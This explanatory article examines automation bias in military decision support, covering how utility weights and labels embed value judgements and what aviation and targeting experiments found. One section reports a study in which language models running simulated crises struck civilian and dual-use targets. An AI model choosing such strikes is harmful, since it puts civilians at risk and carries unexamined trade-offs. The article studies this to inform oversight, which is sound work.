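# Automation bias in military decision-making: how recommendations from powerful systems come to decide outcomes

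## Military decision support and the problem of over-reliance

A military decision support system is software that analyses data and offers a person assessments or recommended actions, which the person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such software to find vehicles in drone footage, sort intercepted calls, warn of approaching threats, list possible targets and compare ways of striking them. An officer still formally decides whether to use force. Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy and the available evidence warrant. An officer affected by it may approve a strike that they would have rejected had they examined the evidence independently.

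Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace military decision support software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees to which developers gradually added expert knowledge. Developers now train models on large bodies of data instead of writing out every rule. Demand has grown because headquarters receive more reports than their staff can work through in time, which Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, attributes to the spread of sensors and drones. Software can merge those reports into a common operational picture, a shared view of which forces are where, and can draft courses of action in a fraction of the time human planners need.

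Suppose an operator is on duty at a military base outside a town. A pickup truck leaves the main road and drives towards the gate, which it will reach in about three minutes. The operator sees it only through a drone camera and on a screen where software has labelled it hostile. A second drone overhead carries a missile, and the operator has authority to order a strike. The operator must judge whether the truck is carrying attackers or a farmer who took a wrong turning.

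### Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

In Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023), the record of an expert panel in The Hague, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska distinguishes decision-making systems from decision support systems by how data processing is connected to physical force. A decision-making system can complete the whole process because its software connects to a weapon, whereas a decision support system only produces an output that a person has to turn into action.

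American policy uses finer categories. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets on its own. Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can also select and engage targets on its own, but it lets a person end the engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. At the base, an autonomous weapon would detect the truck, classify it and fire without further human input. With a semi-autonomous missile, the operator would select the truck and the missile would home in on it. The labelling software on the operator's screen is neither, because it cannot fire.

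Decision support software and weapons can overlap in function. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may cue potential targets to its operator and prioritize selected targets, and much decision support software does the same. But the directive covers only weapon systems, so its rules on testing, training and interface design would seem to apply to a ranking program built into a missile launcher but not to a similar program on a headquarters computer. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways regard this as a serious gap. They argue that policymakers have largely left such software alone on the flawed presumption that it preserves human judgement as long as it does not itself execute the use of force.

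Public debate mostly uses the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" instead. A human is in the loop when the system cannot use force until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system can act by itself while a person watches and may intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. It also shows that policy can matter as much as engineering in deciding which term applies. The arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can fly the whole mission while a person supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop.

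Neither term has had a firm place in official rules. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the Pentagon revised its autonomous weapons directive in 2023, pointed out that "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than the meaningful human control campaigners want.

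NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April and did not publish. The revised text calls current practice "human in the loop" and envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This can be true of current practice even if the doctrine envisions a different future. Together, the two statements suggest that AI's role may shift from advising to acting.

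### The targeting cycle and the software inside it

Armed forces do not decide on a strike in a single moment. They work through a targeting cycle, the steps from setting an aim through finding, checking and approving a target to the strike and its assessment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest edition of American targeting doctrine open to the public, divides the cycle into six phases:

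1. The commander sets the end state and the objectives.
2. The staff develop targets and put them in order of priority.
3. Analysts work out which weapons or other means could achieve the desired effect on each target.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan the mission and carry it out.
6. The staff assess the result.

The full cycle suits a bridge or a depot that planners can study at length, but they don't have that time with the truck. An earlier edition of the U.S. Department of Defense doctrine separates planned targets from targets of opportunity, which nobody scheduled or even expected. For targets of opportunity, the fifth phase includes a quicker sequence called dynamic targeting: find the object, fix its position and identity, track it, choose and clear a response, engage, and assess. The operator at the base has three minutes for most of these steps.

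Software can enter at nearly every point, and its role changes along the way, starting with filtering. The base receives camera footage, radar tracks and intercepted radio traffic from the whole district, and a program selects a small part of it to show the operator, who will probably never see the rest. Wood and colleagues describe a commercial example from Primer, which claims in its marketing material that its audio tool can scan intercepted speech for place names and weapons, translate it and reduce it to a few bullet points.

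Next, an image model classifies the object as a pickup truck with a weapon mounted on the back and attaches a confidence score. This does not establish that the truck is a lawful target. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the Hague panel that an algorithm supplies only a technical proxy for a legal judgement. Software can detect a rifle or the outline of a tank, but whether soldiers may attack that person or tank at that moment depends on behaviour, the presence of civilians and much else. The word "hostile" on the operator's screen obscures this difference because it looks like a description of the truck but implies that soldiers may attack it.

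A program nominates a target when it combines the classification with other data and puts the object forward for attack. It might nominate the truck because it set out from a suspected weapons store, or because a phone inside it has called a number on a watch list. The program then ranks the truck among the other candidates and may propose an action, such as firing the drone's missile before the truck reaches the first houses. Reporters and researchers attribute some of these functions to several systems, the best known of which are Israel's Lavender and Gospel and the American Maven.

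Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales who also sat on the panel, separated functions that improve awareness of the situation from those that suggest what to do about it. He considered awareness much easier for current systems, and safer, because a detection passes through several people who can catch an error before anyone acts on it. A suggested action goes through far fewer human checks. Wood and colleagues draw a similar line between processing intelligence and nominating targets, though they add that both kinds of software can make the same mistake with the same degree of inaccuracy. The difference is in how much weight the output carries. The human checks Pavlin describes probably also work better against false detections than missed ones, since an analyst can inspect a truck that the software has marked but has no reason to look for one that it has missed.

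Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a longer example of the later stages. An analyst asks for targets in an area, and the system returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each. The analyst picks one and requests strike options. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in position. The revised proposal uses a munition with a larger blast radius and includes a new damage estimate, which the commander and a military lawyer weigh against the risk that the target escapes. A human authorises the strike, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the system has already framed the choice by then. The scenario is an illustration, and they do not measure how strong the framing is. It could also support using the software, because the commander receives a new damage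 estimate that a hurried staff might not have had time to prepare.

The form of the advice matters too. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, contrasted two designs for the panel. One presents only the action with the highest probability. The other presents several actions with the advantages and drawbacks of each, which he thought would leave the user more critical of the output and better able to overcome its mistakes. The second design takes longer to read. Klonowska observed that a user with one hour and a user with five will interact with the same system quite differently, and the operator watching the truck has much less time than either.

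### Right and wrong ways to rely on advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice. For example, an operator might order a strike on a farmer's truck because the software labeled it hostile. An omission error means failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when an operator lets a truck carrying attackers approach because the software never marked it. Klaus applies this distinction to military staffs and warns that commission errors can cause needless death and destruction. He expects the danger to grow when a suggestion matches what the user already preferred, or when the user does not understand how the system works.

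People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, and reject automated advice they should have accepted. An operator who remembers last week's false alarm may dismiss a correct warning today, leaving the base exposed to attack. A safeguard that only made operators more suspicious could therefore prevent deaths from over-reliance but cause others from ignored warnings.

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not, which gives four outcomes. In the table, a missing alert counts as advice to do nothing.

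| Outcome | The screen labels the truck hostile | The screen shows no alert |
|---|---|---|
| The operator follows right advice | The strike stops an attack | A farmer drives on unharmed |
| The operator follows wrong advice | The strike kills a farmer (commission error) | The attackers reach the gate (omission error) |
| The operator rejects right advice | The operator holds fire and the attackers reach the gate | The operator orders a strike on a farmer |
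| The operator rejects wrong advice | The operator holds fire and the farmer lives | The operator spots the attackers unaided and stops them |

The table records what happened, which is a poor guide to whether the operator relied on the system sensibly. An operator who accepts a rare mistake from excellent software has made a commission error, but has not necessarily shown any bias. It is also possible to approve every recommendation without looking and be right all week by luck. The proper standard is justified reliance, which means following a system to the degree that its tested performance in the situation at hand warrants. A single bad strike therefore cannot prove automation bias without information about how reliable the advice usually was in such conditions and what other evidence the operator had or could have obtained.

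The words "in the situation at hand" are important in that definition because the same label should be relied on heavily in some places and doubted in others, even if the software's error rates don't change. In an example with invented figures, the software labels 90 per cent of hostile vehicles correctly and mislabels 5 per cent of civilian ones as hostile. On a quiet road, 1,010 vehicles approach the base over some months, and 10 of them are hostile. The software flags 9 of the 10 hostile vehicles and 50 of the 1,000 civilian ones. About 95 per cent of all its labels are correct, but only 9 of the 59 vehicles it labels hostile, or about 15 per cent, are hostile. An operator who fired at all 59 would destroy 50 civilian vehicles. On a front line where half of 1,000 approaching vehicles are hostile, the same software flags 450 hostile vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so about 95 per cent of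 its "hostile" labels are correct.

In practice the error rates would also change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. An image model trained on trucks in open desert may do worse among olive groves, in which case test results from the desert would overstate how far the operator should trust it. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as when the truck will reach the gate, from predictions about human behaviour, such as what its driver intends, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. The operator may see both kinds of prediction on the same screen in the same typeface.

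### The claim that recommendations decide

Operators are always formally allowed to reject a system's recommendation, but critics of decision support doubt how much this matters. The argument that a recommendation can determine the outcome even when a person formally decides has four steps.

1. A recommendation already contains value judgements. To propose a strike on the truck, software needs some measure of how bad it would be to kill a farmer compared with letting an attacker through. Such a measure is called a utility, a number that expresses how good or bad an outcome is taken to be. Someone chose it before the truck appeared.
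2. People sometimes follow wrong advice, even when evidence against it is within reach.
3. Stronger systems leave the operator less to contribute. As the software improves, the operator's own view corrects it less often, and the operator may slide into dependence, the condition of being unable to do the task, or to check the advice, without the system.
4. Refusing becomes costly. An operator who overrules the screen and turns out to be wrong may have to answer for the deaths at the gate, while one who followed it can point to the label. The recommendation is then practically binding: the operator may formally refuse it but has little real ability or incentive to do so.

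## How a recommendation based on utility contains a decision

People call a decision support system "utility-based" in two senses. In the technical sense, the software calculates which action has the highest expected utility. In the everyday sense, armed forces buy the system because it is useful. A screen that plots every vehicle near the base may be very useful without calculating any utilities, and a program that maximises expected utility may value outcomes in ways that no officer would accept.

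The everyday sense of "utility" matters here because makers who want to sell something useful tend to move from showing information to giving answers. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave operators detailed, lightly filtered information about the missiles and missions. The other showed the same information graphically while a search algorithm narrowed down the possible solutions. In preliminary results, military users generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but felt the graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem fully. A manufacturer can reduce the workload by automating more, and it will probably hear complaints about overwork more often than about missing information, because operators notice overwork sooner.

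Some recent American military projects use AI to recommend what to do. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) distinguishes systems such as the TITAN ground station, which combines and displays battlefield data, from projects such as Thunderforge, which uses language models to draft operations plans and suggest courses of action. Civilian systems are often designed to give recommendations too. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) observe that many AI systems give a finished recommendation without supporting the rest of the decision-making process, and that alternatives to this design are rare.

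### The threshold for engaging

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is an action, *s* is a possible state of the world, P(s) is the probability of that state, and U(a, s) is the utility of taking the action if that state is the true one. The system recommends the action with the highest expected utility (EU).

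The truck has two possible states, hostile and civilian, and there are initially two actions, engage and hold. Let P be the probability that the truck is hostile. C_fp is the cost of a false positive (striking a civilian), and C_fn is the cost of a false negative (sparing an attacker). A cost is a negative utility, and a correct decision has a cost of zero to keep the sums short.

Engaging goes wrong only if the truck is civilian, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C_fp. Holding goes wrong only if the truck is hostile, so its expected cost is P × C_fn. Engaging is the better action when

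(1 − P) × C_fp < P × C_fn

Adding P × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < P × (C_fp + C_fn), and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

P > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose the software puts P at 0.30 and its developers have set C_fn at 10. The table shows what happens as they vary the other cost.

| Cost of striking a civilian | Threshold for P | Expected cost of engaging | Expected cost of holding | Advice at P = 0.30 |
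|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.286 | 2.8 | 3.0 | Engage |
| 5 | 0.333 | 3.5 | 3.0 | Hold |
| 10 | 0.500 | 7.0 | 3.0 | Hold |
| 90 | 0.900 | 63.0 | 3.0 | Hold |

Between the first row and the second, the advice changes from "engage" to "hold", although the drone footage, the radar track and the estimate of 30 per cent are the same. The only difference is that someone rated the death of a farmer at 5 instead of 4. The advice changes at about 4.29, where engaging and holding have the same expected harm.

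The threshold depends only on the ratio of the weights given to the two errors. A threshold below one half means that whoever set the weights treated killing a farmer as less bad than missing an attacker. That judgement may be defensible if an attack would kill many people at the base, but somebody has to defend it. An operator who sees only the word "engage" is never asked whether to fire on a 30 per cent chance, and might well refuse if asked directly.

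### The same judgement inside a label

Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people and machines pick out signals from noise, leads to the same threshold by another route. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, whose main subject is how much a person contributes to a decision made with a machine, give the best criterion for someone working alone as

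β* = ((1 − P_s) / P_s) × ((V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN))

P_s is the share of all vehicles that are hostile, before anyone looks at the evidence about this one. The four V terms are the values of rightly holding fire (V_TN), striking a civilian (V_FP), rightly striking an attacker (V_TP) and sparing an attacker (V_FN). The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the vehicle is hostile than if it is civilian. The observer should treat the vehicle as hostile when this ratio exceeds β*.

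If correct decisions have a value of zero, the second fraction reduces to C_fp / C_fn. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the initial odds gives the odds after seeing the evidence, P / (1 − P). The rule therefore becomes P / (1 − P) > C_fp / C_fn, which rearranges to the threshold for engaging.

On the quiet road in the earlier example, 10 of 1,010 vehicles were hostile, so the initial odds were 1 to 100. With C_fn at 10, the criterion is 50 if the penalty for striking a civilian is 5, and 40 if it is 4. An estimate of 30 per cent implies a likelihood ratio of about 43, which meets the criterion of 40 but not the criterion of 50.

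The signal-detection version also shows that the label itself contains a value judgement, even if the software recommends nothing. Douer and Meyer point out that a system which sorts things into two classes has its own preset criterion, a fixed cutoff against which it compares a measurement. The imaginary labelling software at the base flags 90 per cent of hostile vehicles and 5 per cent of civilian ones. Its developers could have picked a stricter cutoff that would flag fewer farmers and miss more attackers, so the label "hostile" reflects the trade-off they chose. The label's likelihood ratio is 18 (90 divided by 5), which is far below either criterion. An operator on the quiet road who treated every such label as a reason to fire would be acting as if the harm of killing a farmer were less than 1.8 on a scale where the harm of missing an attacker is 10.

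It may be hard to find out who chose these numbers. A developer may have set them during design, a commander may have set them for one mission, or nobody may have set them deliberately. An engineer who picks the cutoff with the fewest total errors in testing has treated the two kinds of error as equally bad, perhaps without thinking of it as a moral choice.

A display that gave the 30 per cent estimate, the threshold of 28.6 per cent and the two costs would let the operator object that a cost of 4 is too low. Without these figures, the operator sees the same "engage" whether the estimate is 29 per cent or 99 per cent, which also makes it harder to combine the advice with other evidence. In Douer and Meyer's ideal case, the user demands less evidence of their own after an alarm and more when there is no alarm. Their calculation assumes that the user knows the system's properties perfectly,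 but the operator at the base does not.

### What each form of advice leaves out

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation, with the machine taking over more of the task at each level. Four forms of support from the lower and middle part of such a scale show how automation affects the operator's view of the truck.

| What the operator receives | What drops out of view |
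|---|---|
| Raw data, such as footage, a radar track and an intercepted call | Whatever the sensors missed or a filter held back |
| A ranked list of options with scores | The weights behind the scores, and any option the software did not generate |
| A single recommendation | The other options, and how narrowly they lost |
| A strike that goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it | The need for anyone to judge the strike right before it happens |

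With civilian harm weighted at 4, the expected loss is 2.8 for engaging and 3.0 for holding. A ranked list with these scores would show a near tie, and a careful operator might check the footage again. A single recommendation to engage hides how close the scores are.

Letting an operator veto a launch, instead of requiring approval, changes what happens when the operator does nothing. Cummings and colleagues describe the two modes of the American Patriot air defence missile. In the semi-automatic mode, which they call management by consent, an operator must approve a launch. In the automatic mode, or management by exception, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. If the operator hesitates or is distracted, the missile launches in the automatic mode but not in the semi-automatic one. The evidence and the utilities may be identical in both modes, but the designers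 have decided whether the system launches when the operator is unsure.

Leaving out an option can do more harm than ranking the options badly. Suppose the guards could also lower a barrier and fire a warning flare. With invented figures again, the harm is 1 if the driver is a farmer, who gets a fright, and 4 if the truck carries attackers, who then attack at the barrier instead of the gate. At P = 0.30 the expected harm is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9, which is lower than for either engaging or holding fire. Software whose developers listed only those two actions will never propose the barrier. An operator who distrusts the advice to engage may still choose from the software's list and hold fire, which has the highest expected harm of the three.

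A person may think of the barrier without help, and a longer list would take up some of the three minutes. But a short list should at least not look complete when it isn't.

### Recommendations for a "sole decision-maker"

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) is a white paper by HENSOLDT, a German sensor manufacturer, and Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute. It works through three imagined scenarios and states that the human must remain the "final and sole decision-maker", but the scenarios differ considerably in how much they leave this person to decide.

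In the first case, a submarine's camera mast picks up three vessels. Software labels two of them civilian but cannot classify the third with confidence. In a worked example with a real image, the classifier gives 28 per cent to "training ship", which the white paper treats as a rather civilian class, and 20 per cent to "patrol boat", a military one. The system warns the officer rather than simply choosing the label with the higher score. It highlights the parts of the image behind each label, and a side panel shows what a mistake would lead to, a collision if the vessel were a fishing boat or an attack if it were a warship. The officer sees that the military score rests on an object at the bow, zooms in and recognises a harpoon for whaling. The submarine dives to a safe depth to avoid the boat.

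This is a good design, because the software leaves the question open and the officer answers it with knowledge that the classifier lacks. But people had already made some judgements before the officer saw the warning. Someone classed training ships as civilian, although navies run them too, and someone decided how close two scores must be for the warning to appear. If the harpoon had raised the military score well above the other, the officer might have seen an ordinary label and no warning.

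The second scenario is much like the truck at the gate. An airborne sensor monitors the area around a military camp and detects a fast vehicle to the south and a group to the east. The system identifies the group as people with high confidence but cannot determine whether they are playing, running or digging. A message informs the officer that the system has already put the guards on standby. Close-up cameras then show that the people are children, and the system recommends asking the local police to escort them away. The other camera shows armed people on a truck that has turned towards the camp, so the system raises the threat level and recommends stronger countermeasures.

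These recommendations come from a rule engine, a program that matches sensor data to rules. A knowledge engineer writes the rules before the system goes into operation, drawing on standard procedures and the mission's rules of engagement. The officer may act before the system recommends anything, wait for more information or overrule it. These powers matter most when the officer has heard something over the radio that is not in the system's data. But the engineer has already decided what counts as a higher threat and which response goes with it.

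HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB argue that built-in explanations let the user check whether a recommendation is plausible. The explanations they describe in most detail show how much an object's speed, direction and similar features contributed to the threat assessment. These help the officer judge whether the truck is dangerous, but they are less help in judging whether the danger justifies one countermeasure over another, because that also depends on the utilities.

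In the third scenario, which goes furthest, an operator monitors a divided city with the help of a chat assistant. An enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school, and the operator asks whether it is an eligible target. The assistant answers that it is not, because of the school. Meanwhile, a second assistant predicts the route of a hostile convoy and identifies an area where a strike would satisfy the rules without harming civilians or protected buildings. Once the convoy has passed the designated coordinates, the assistant reports that it is now a valid target. The operator verifies this and approves.

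The scenario describes the verification in one short sentence, so it is unclear what the operator checks. By then the assistant has answered the legal question and chosen the place and the moment. If the operator confirms only that the convoy has passed the coordinates, the approval amounts to checking a measurement. The white paper warns that an assistant that retrieves its rules from outside sources could make inappropriate suggestions if those sources are outdated, biased or wrong.

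All three scenarios are illustrations in which the system and the officer perform well, so they give no evidence of how officers would behave with a misleading recommendation. But they present what people who build such systems consider good practice, and they show that a design can preserve every formal power of the human and still determine most of the answer in advance.

### Advice about where to look

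Software can also influence a decision earlier, by directing the operator's attention. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) built a system of this kind for a simulated rescue mission. One person supervised eight robots that had eight minutes to bring 22 tokens out of a building. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end, so each robot lost cancelled out one token.

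The researchers divided the mission into eight one-minute periods and allowed 24 possible orders of priority in each, giving about 110 billion combinations. A search algorithm looked for the combination with the highest predicted score. Their model predicted that operators who followed the combination it found would score nearly three points more than operators in an earlier study had scored without it.

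Twelve people then tried three versions. In the manual version they chose which robot to attend to, in the guided version the screen highlighted the recommended robots, and in the automatic version the computer selected the next robot, although users could switch selections off. Choices matched the scheme about 50 per cent of the time in the manual version, 60 per cent in the guided one and more than 95 per cent in the automatic one, compared with 30 per cent for random choice. Highlighting therefore changed behaviour only modestly, while automatic selection almost replaced the users' own choice.

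Following the scheme did not produce the predicted gain. Scores in the three versions did not differ significantly, though with 12 participants a moderate difference could have gone undetected. People took about 1.6 seconds longer over each robot when the computer had selected it, apparently because they first had to work out what was going on. In the model, this time was the same however the robot was selected. Eight of the 12 preferred the guided version, and several said it had alerted them to robots they would otherwise have missed. People reported a lower workload with the automatic version.

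The choice of utilities does not always change the recommendation. Crandall and colleagues also varied the relative value of tokens and robots to look for a better scheme, but found none. The best plan was to send in just enough robots for each to bring out a token in time, which both saved robots and collected tokens. Utilities affect the advice only when the available actions trade one good against another and the case is close enough. With the truck at P = 0.95 and C_fn still at 10, the advice is to engage at any civilian cost below 190. Setting that cost at 4 or 5 therefore makes no difference at P = 0.95, but it decides the recommendation at P = 0.30.

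### Status displays and command displays

Aviation researchers have tested whether it matters if a system shows the user the situation or the action to take. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

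Accurate information improved the pilots' handling with either display. With inaccurate information, they did worse than the pilots who had no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

Because the experiment included an unaided group for comparison, it is strong evidence that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. However, the groups were small, and status displays also did harm when they described the ice wrongly. The two displays probably differed because a pilot told only about the icing condition still has to work out a response, and may notice while doing so that something does not fit. A pilot who receives a command can skip that step. This would explain why status displays tend to be slower to use but safer when they are wrong, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

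*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment that varied how early and how much a computer helped pilots. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three designs, with ten pilots per design. In the first, pilots sketched a route and the computer calculated fuel and arrival time. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. In the third, the computer suggested a route by itself as soon as it detected a problem, using its default limits of no turbulence and no rain.

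Those defaults are a value judgement that puts a smooth flight ahead of fuel and time, and they applied before the pilot had expressed any preference. One pilot using the second design chose the trade-off himself by asking for a route with light turbulence and light rain. Pilots using the third design could also change the limits, but they saw a proposal from the start.

The program was also built to treat weather forecasts as certain, which led it to suggest a poor route in one of the four test cases. In a different case, a pilot with only the sketching tool adjusted his southern route because he thought a storm might drift further south than forecast. Layton and colleagues concluded that the system's design strongly influenced both how pilots explored the problem and how well they performed. They found no apparent link between performance and flying experience, so experience alone should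 not be expected to protect a user from a poor design.

*Beyond Recommendations*, a newer study, complicates the choice between status and command. It compared recommendations with continuous support, which helps the pilot throughout the flight and not only at the moment of decision, by having 32 professional pilots decide where to divert a flight. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and it led to faster decisions when combined with recommendations, although events could disrupt its benefits. This suggests that a recommendation displaces less of a person's judgement if they have already been following the situation when it arrives. An operator called to the screen three minutes before the truck reaches the gate has not been following the situation.

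Pilots are trained, careful professionals whose decisions affect lives, so these findings are relevant to armed forces. The findings apply imperfectly, however, because a pilot can often see ice or feel turbulence, whereas the operator sees the truck only through the same equipment that supplies the software's data.

### Values without a written number

In the truck example, an auditor could in principle open the program and find the figure of 4. A language model contains no such figure. Any values it places on outcomes come from training on large amounts of text and later training by its developers, and they are spread through its parameters. If the operator asks it whether to strike the truck, its answer will reflect some balance between killing a farmer and missing an attacker, although nobody wrote that balance down.

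The practical way to find out is to put the model in many comparable situations and record what it chooses. Drinkall did this with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 90 simulated crises, 30 for each model. In each crisis, the same model ran six imaginary nations that interacted over 14 turns. Each turn, every nation could pick three actions from a list of 30, including diplomacy, posturing, and strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. A dual-use target, such as a railway station or a power plant, serves both soldiers and civilians.

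Drinkall estimated civilian casualties for each dual-use or civilian target using three past attacks of the same type. The estimate was 5 for a bridge, for example, and 210 for a hospital.

| Result for each model | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Share of simulations with at least one such strike | about two thirds | about one third | about one sixth |
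| Average strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The average expected harm of a dual-use or civilian strike also rose during the crises, from 16.5 casualties in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall concludes that an armed force that chooses a model also chooses a level of legal and moral risk. The difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 supports this. But GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either of them in the number of civilian strikes, and the figures for dual-use strikes were too close to separate the three models.

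The benchmark has limits as a guide to real advice. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The models acted as national governments rather than advising an officer. The study had no human comparison group, so the results cannot establish that the models were more violent than people would have been. The models were also general-purpose, without military adaptation, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the individual scores are weak evidence about what a force would buy today. The method should still apply to newer models. A buyer can measure a model's implicit trade-offs before deployment, even if nobody can read them directly from the program.

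### Whether the values are really the commander's

A defender of decision support can reply that commanders supply the values. They issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when and against whom soldiers may use force, and the software applies them, as in the camp scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB. American forces have even used a number for civilian harm, the non-combatant casualty value, which is an expected number of civilian casualties that can require approval at a higher level. Drinkall cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike with a value of 35 could need approval from as high as the Secretary of Defense.

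Such a number determines who must approve a strike, but not how probable it must be that the truck is hostile, or whether the program should rank the barrier above the missile when the rules permit both. Rules mostly forbid some actions and allow others, but a program that maximises utility also needs weights to choose among the allowed ones. Someone has to supply these weights when the rules are turned into code. If an engineer supplies them and the commander never sees them, the defence fails.

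It largely succeeds if the commander sets the ratio of costs, understands that a ratio of 4 to 10 means firing on a 30 per cent chance, and can change it when the mission changes. The recommendation then passes on a commander's decision, and the operator is no less free than other soldiers under orders. The recommendation still contains a value judgement before the truck appears, but an accountable person has made it knowingly.

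When human staffs make recommendations, they also decide what the commander sees, leave options off the list and weigh lives without stating any numbers. A commander given only one course of action has no more choice when it comes from a staff than when it comes from a program. Software does have one advantage, because an auditor can test it on thousands of versions of the same case to find the exact point at which its advice changes, which nobody can do with a staff.

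This is a good reason not to assume that human advice is neutral, but it differs from a machine's recommendation. A commander can ask a staff officer why nobody considered the barrier, and may have a revised plan in a minute. A rule engine that doesn't include the barrier as an option cannot propose it. A language model probably could, but HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB acknowledge that such models lack interpretability, so the commander would learn little about why the option was missing.

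The other difference is scale. A staff officer who undervalues civilian lives distorts the advice at one headquarters, and a colleague may disagree. If forty bases run the same software and an update lowers the penalty for civilian harm from 5 to 4, the advice changes at all forty for every truck with a probability between 28.6 and 33.3 per cent.

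## Do people follow wrong recommendations? What the experiments found

A mistaken recommendation to fire on a farmer's truck can kill someone only if the operator follows it. War records rarely show how often operators reject such recommendations, because nobody knows what an operator would have decided without the software. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately give wrong advice, leave participants enough evidence to find the mistake, and compare them with people who received no advice. They did this first with simulated aircraft, and more recently with soldiers identifying targets or approving strikes.

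### Silent computers and false instructions

The method comes largely from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, while the other half had only their instruments. The students without the computer performed better, and Aviation Today (2000) reported that their response rate was far higher than the aided group's.

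The unaided group's better performance shows that students could do the task from the instruments, so the task's difficulty cannot explain why the aided group did worse. Researchers can also count omission and commission errors separately, because the computer can either fail to report a fault that the instruments show or recommend an action that the instruments contradict.

Researchers who want to observe errors have to make the computer fail fairly often in a short session. A computer that fails once in a thousand flights could prevent far more accidents than it causes, so the experiment does not show that pilots would be safer without computers. The volunteers were also students, whose mistakes put no careers or passengers at risk.

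Adding a second person to catch mistakes, as armed forces often do, may help less than it seems. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events the automation failed to report (omission errors) and to follow automated directives that contradicted other information (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A commander and a military lawyer looking at the same label on the same screen may therefore provide less than two independent checks.

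Professional pilots also make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of modern airliners, whose cockpits have screens in place of most dials, in simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, so it may just be that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable.

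Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that was never there. In an investigation after a strike, an operator may sincerely but wrongly say that the drone footage showed a gun on the truck, because the label led them to expect one.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous in cars. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. They resemble an operator who assumes the software would have raised an alarm if the truck were dangerous.

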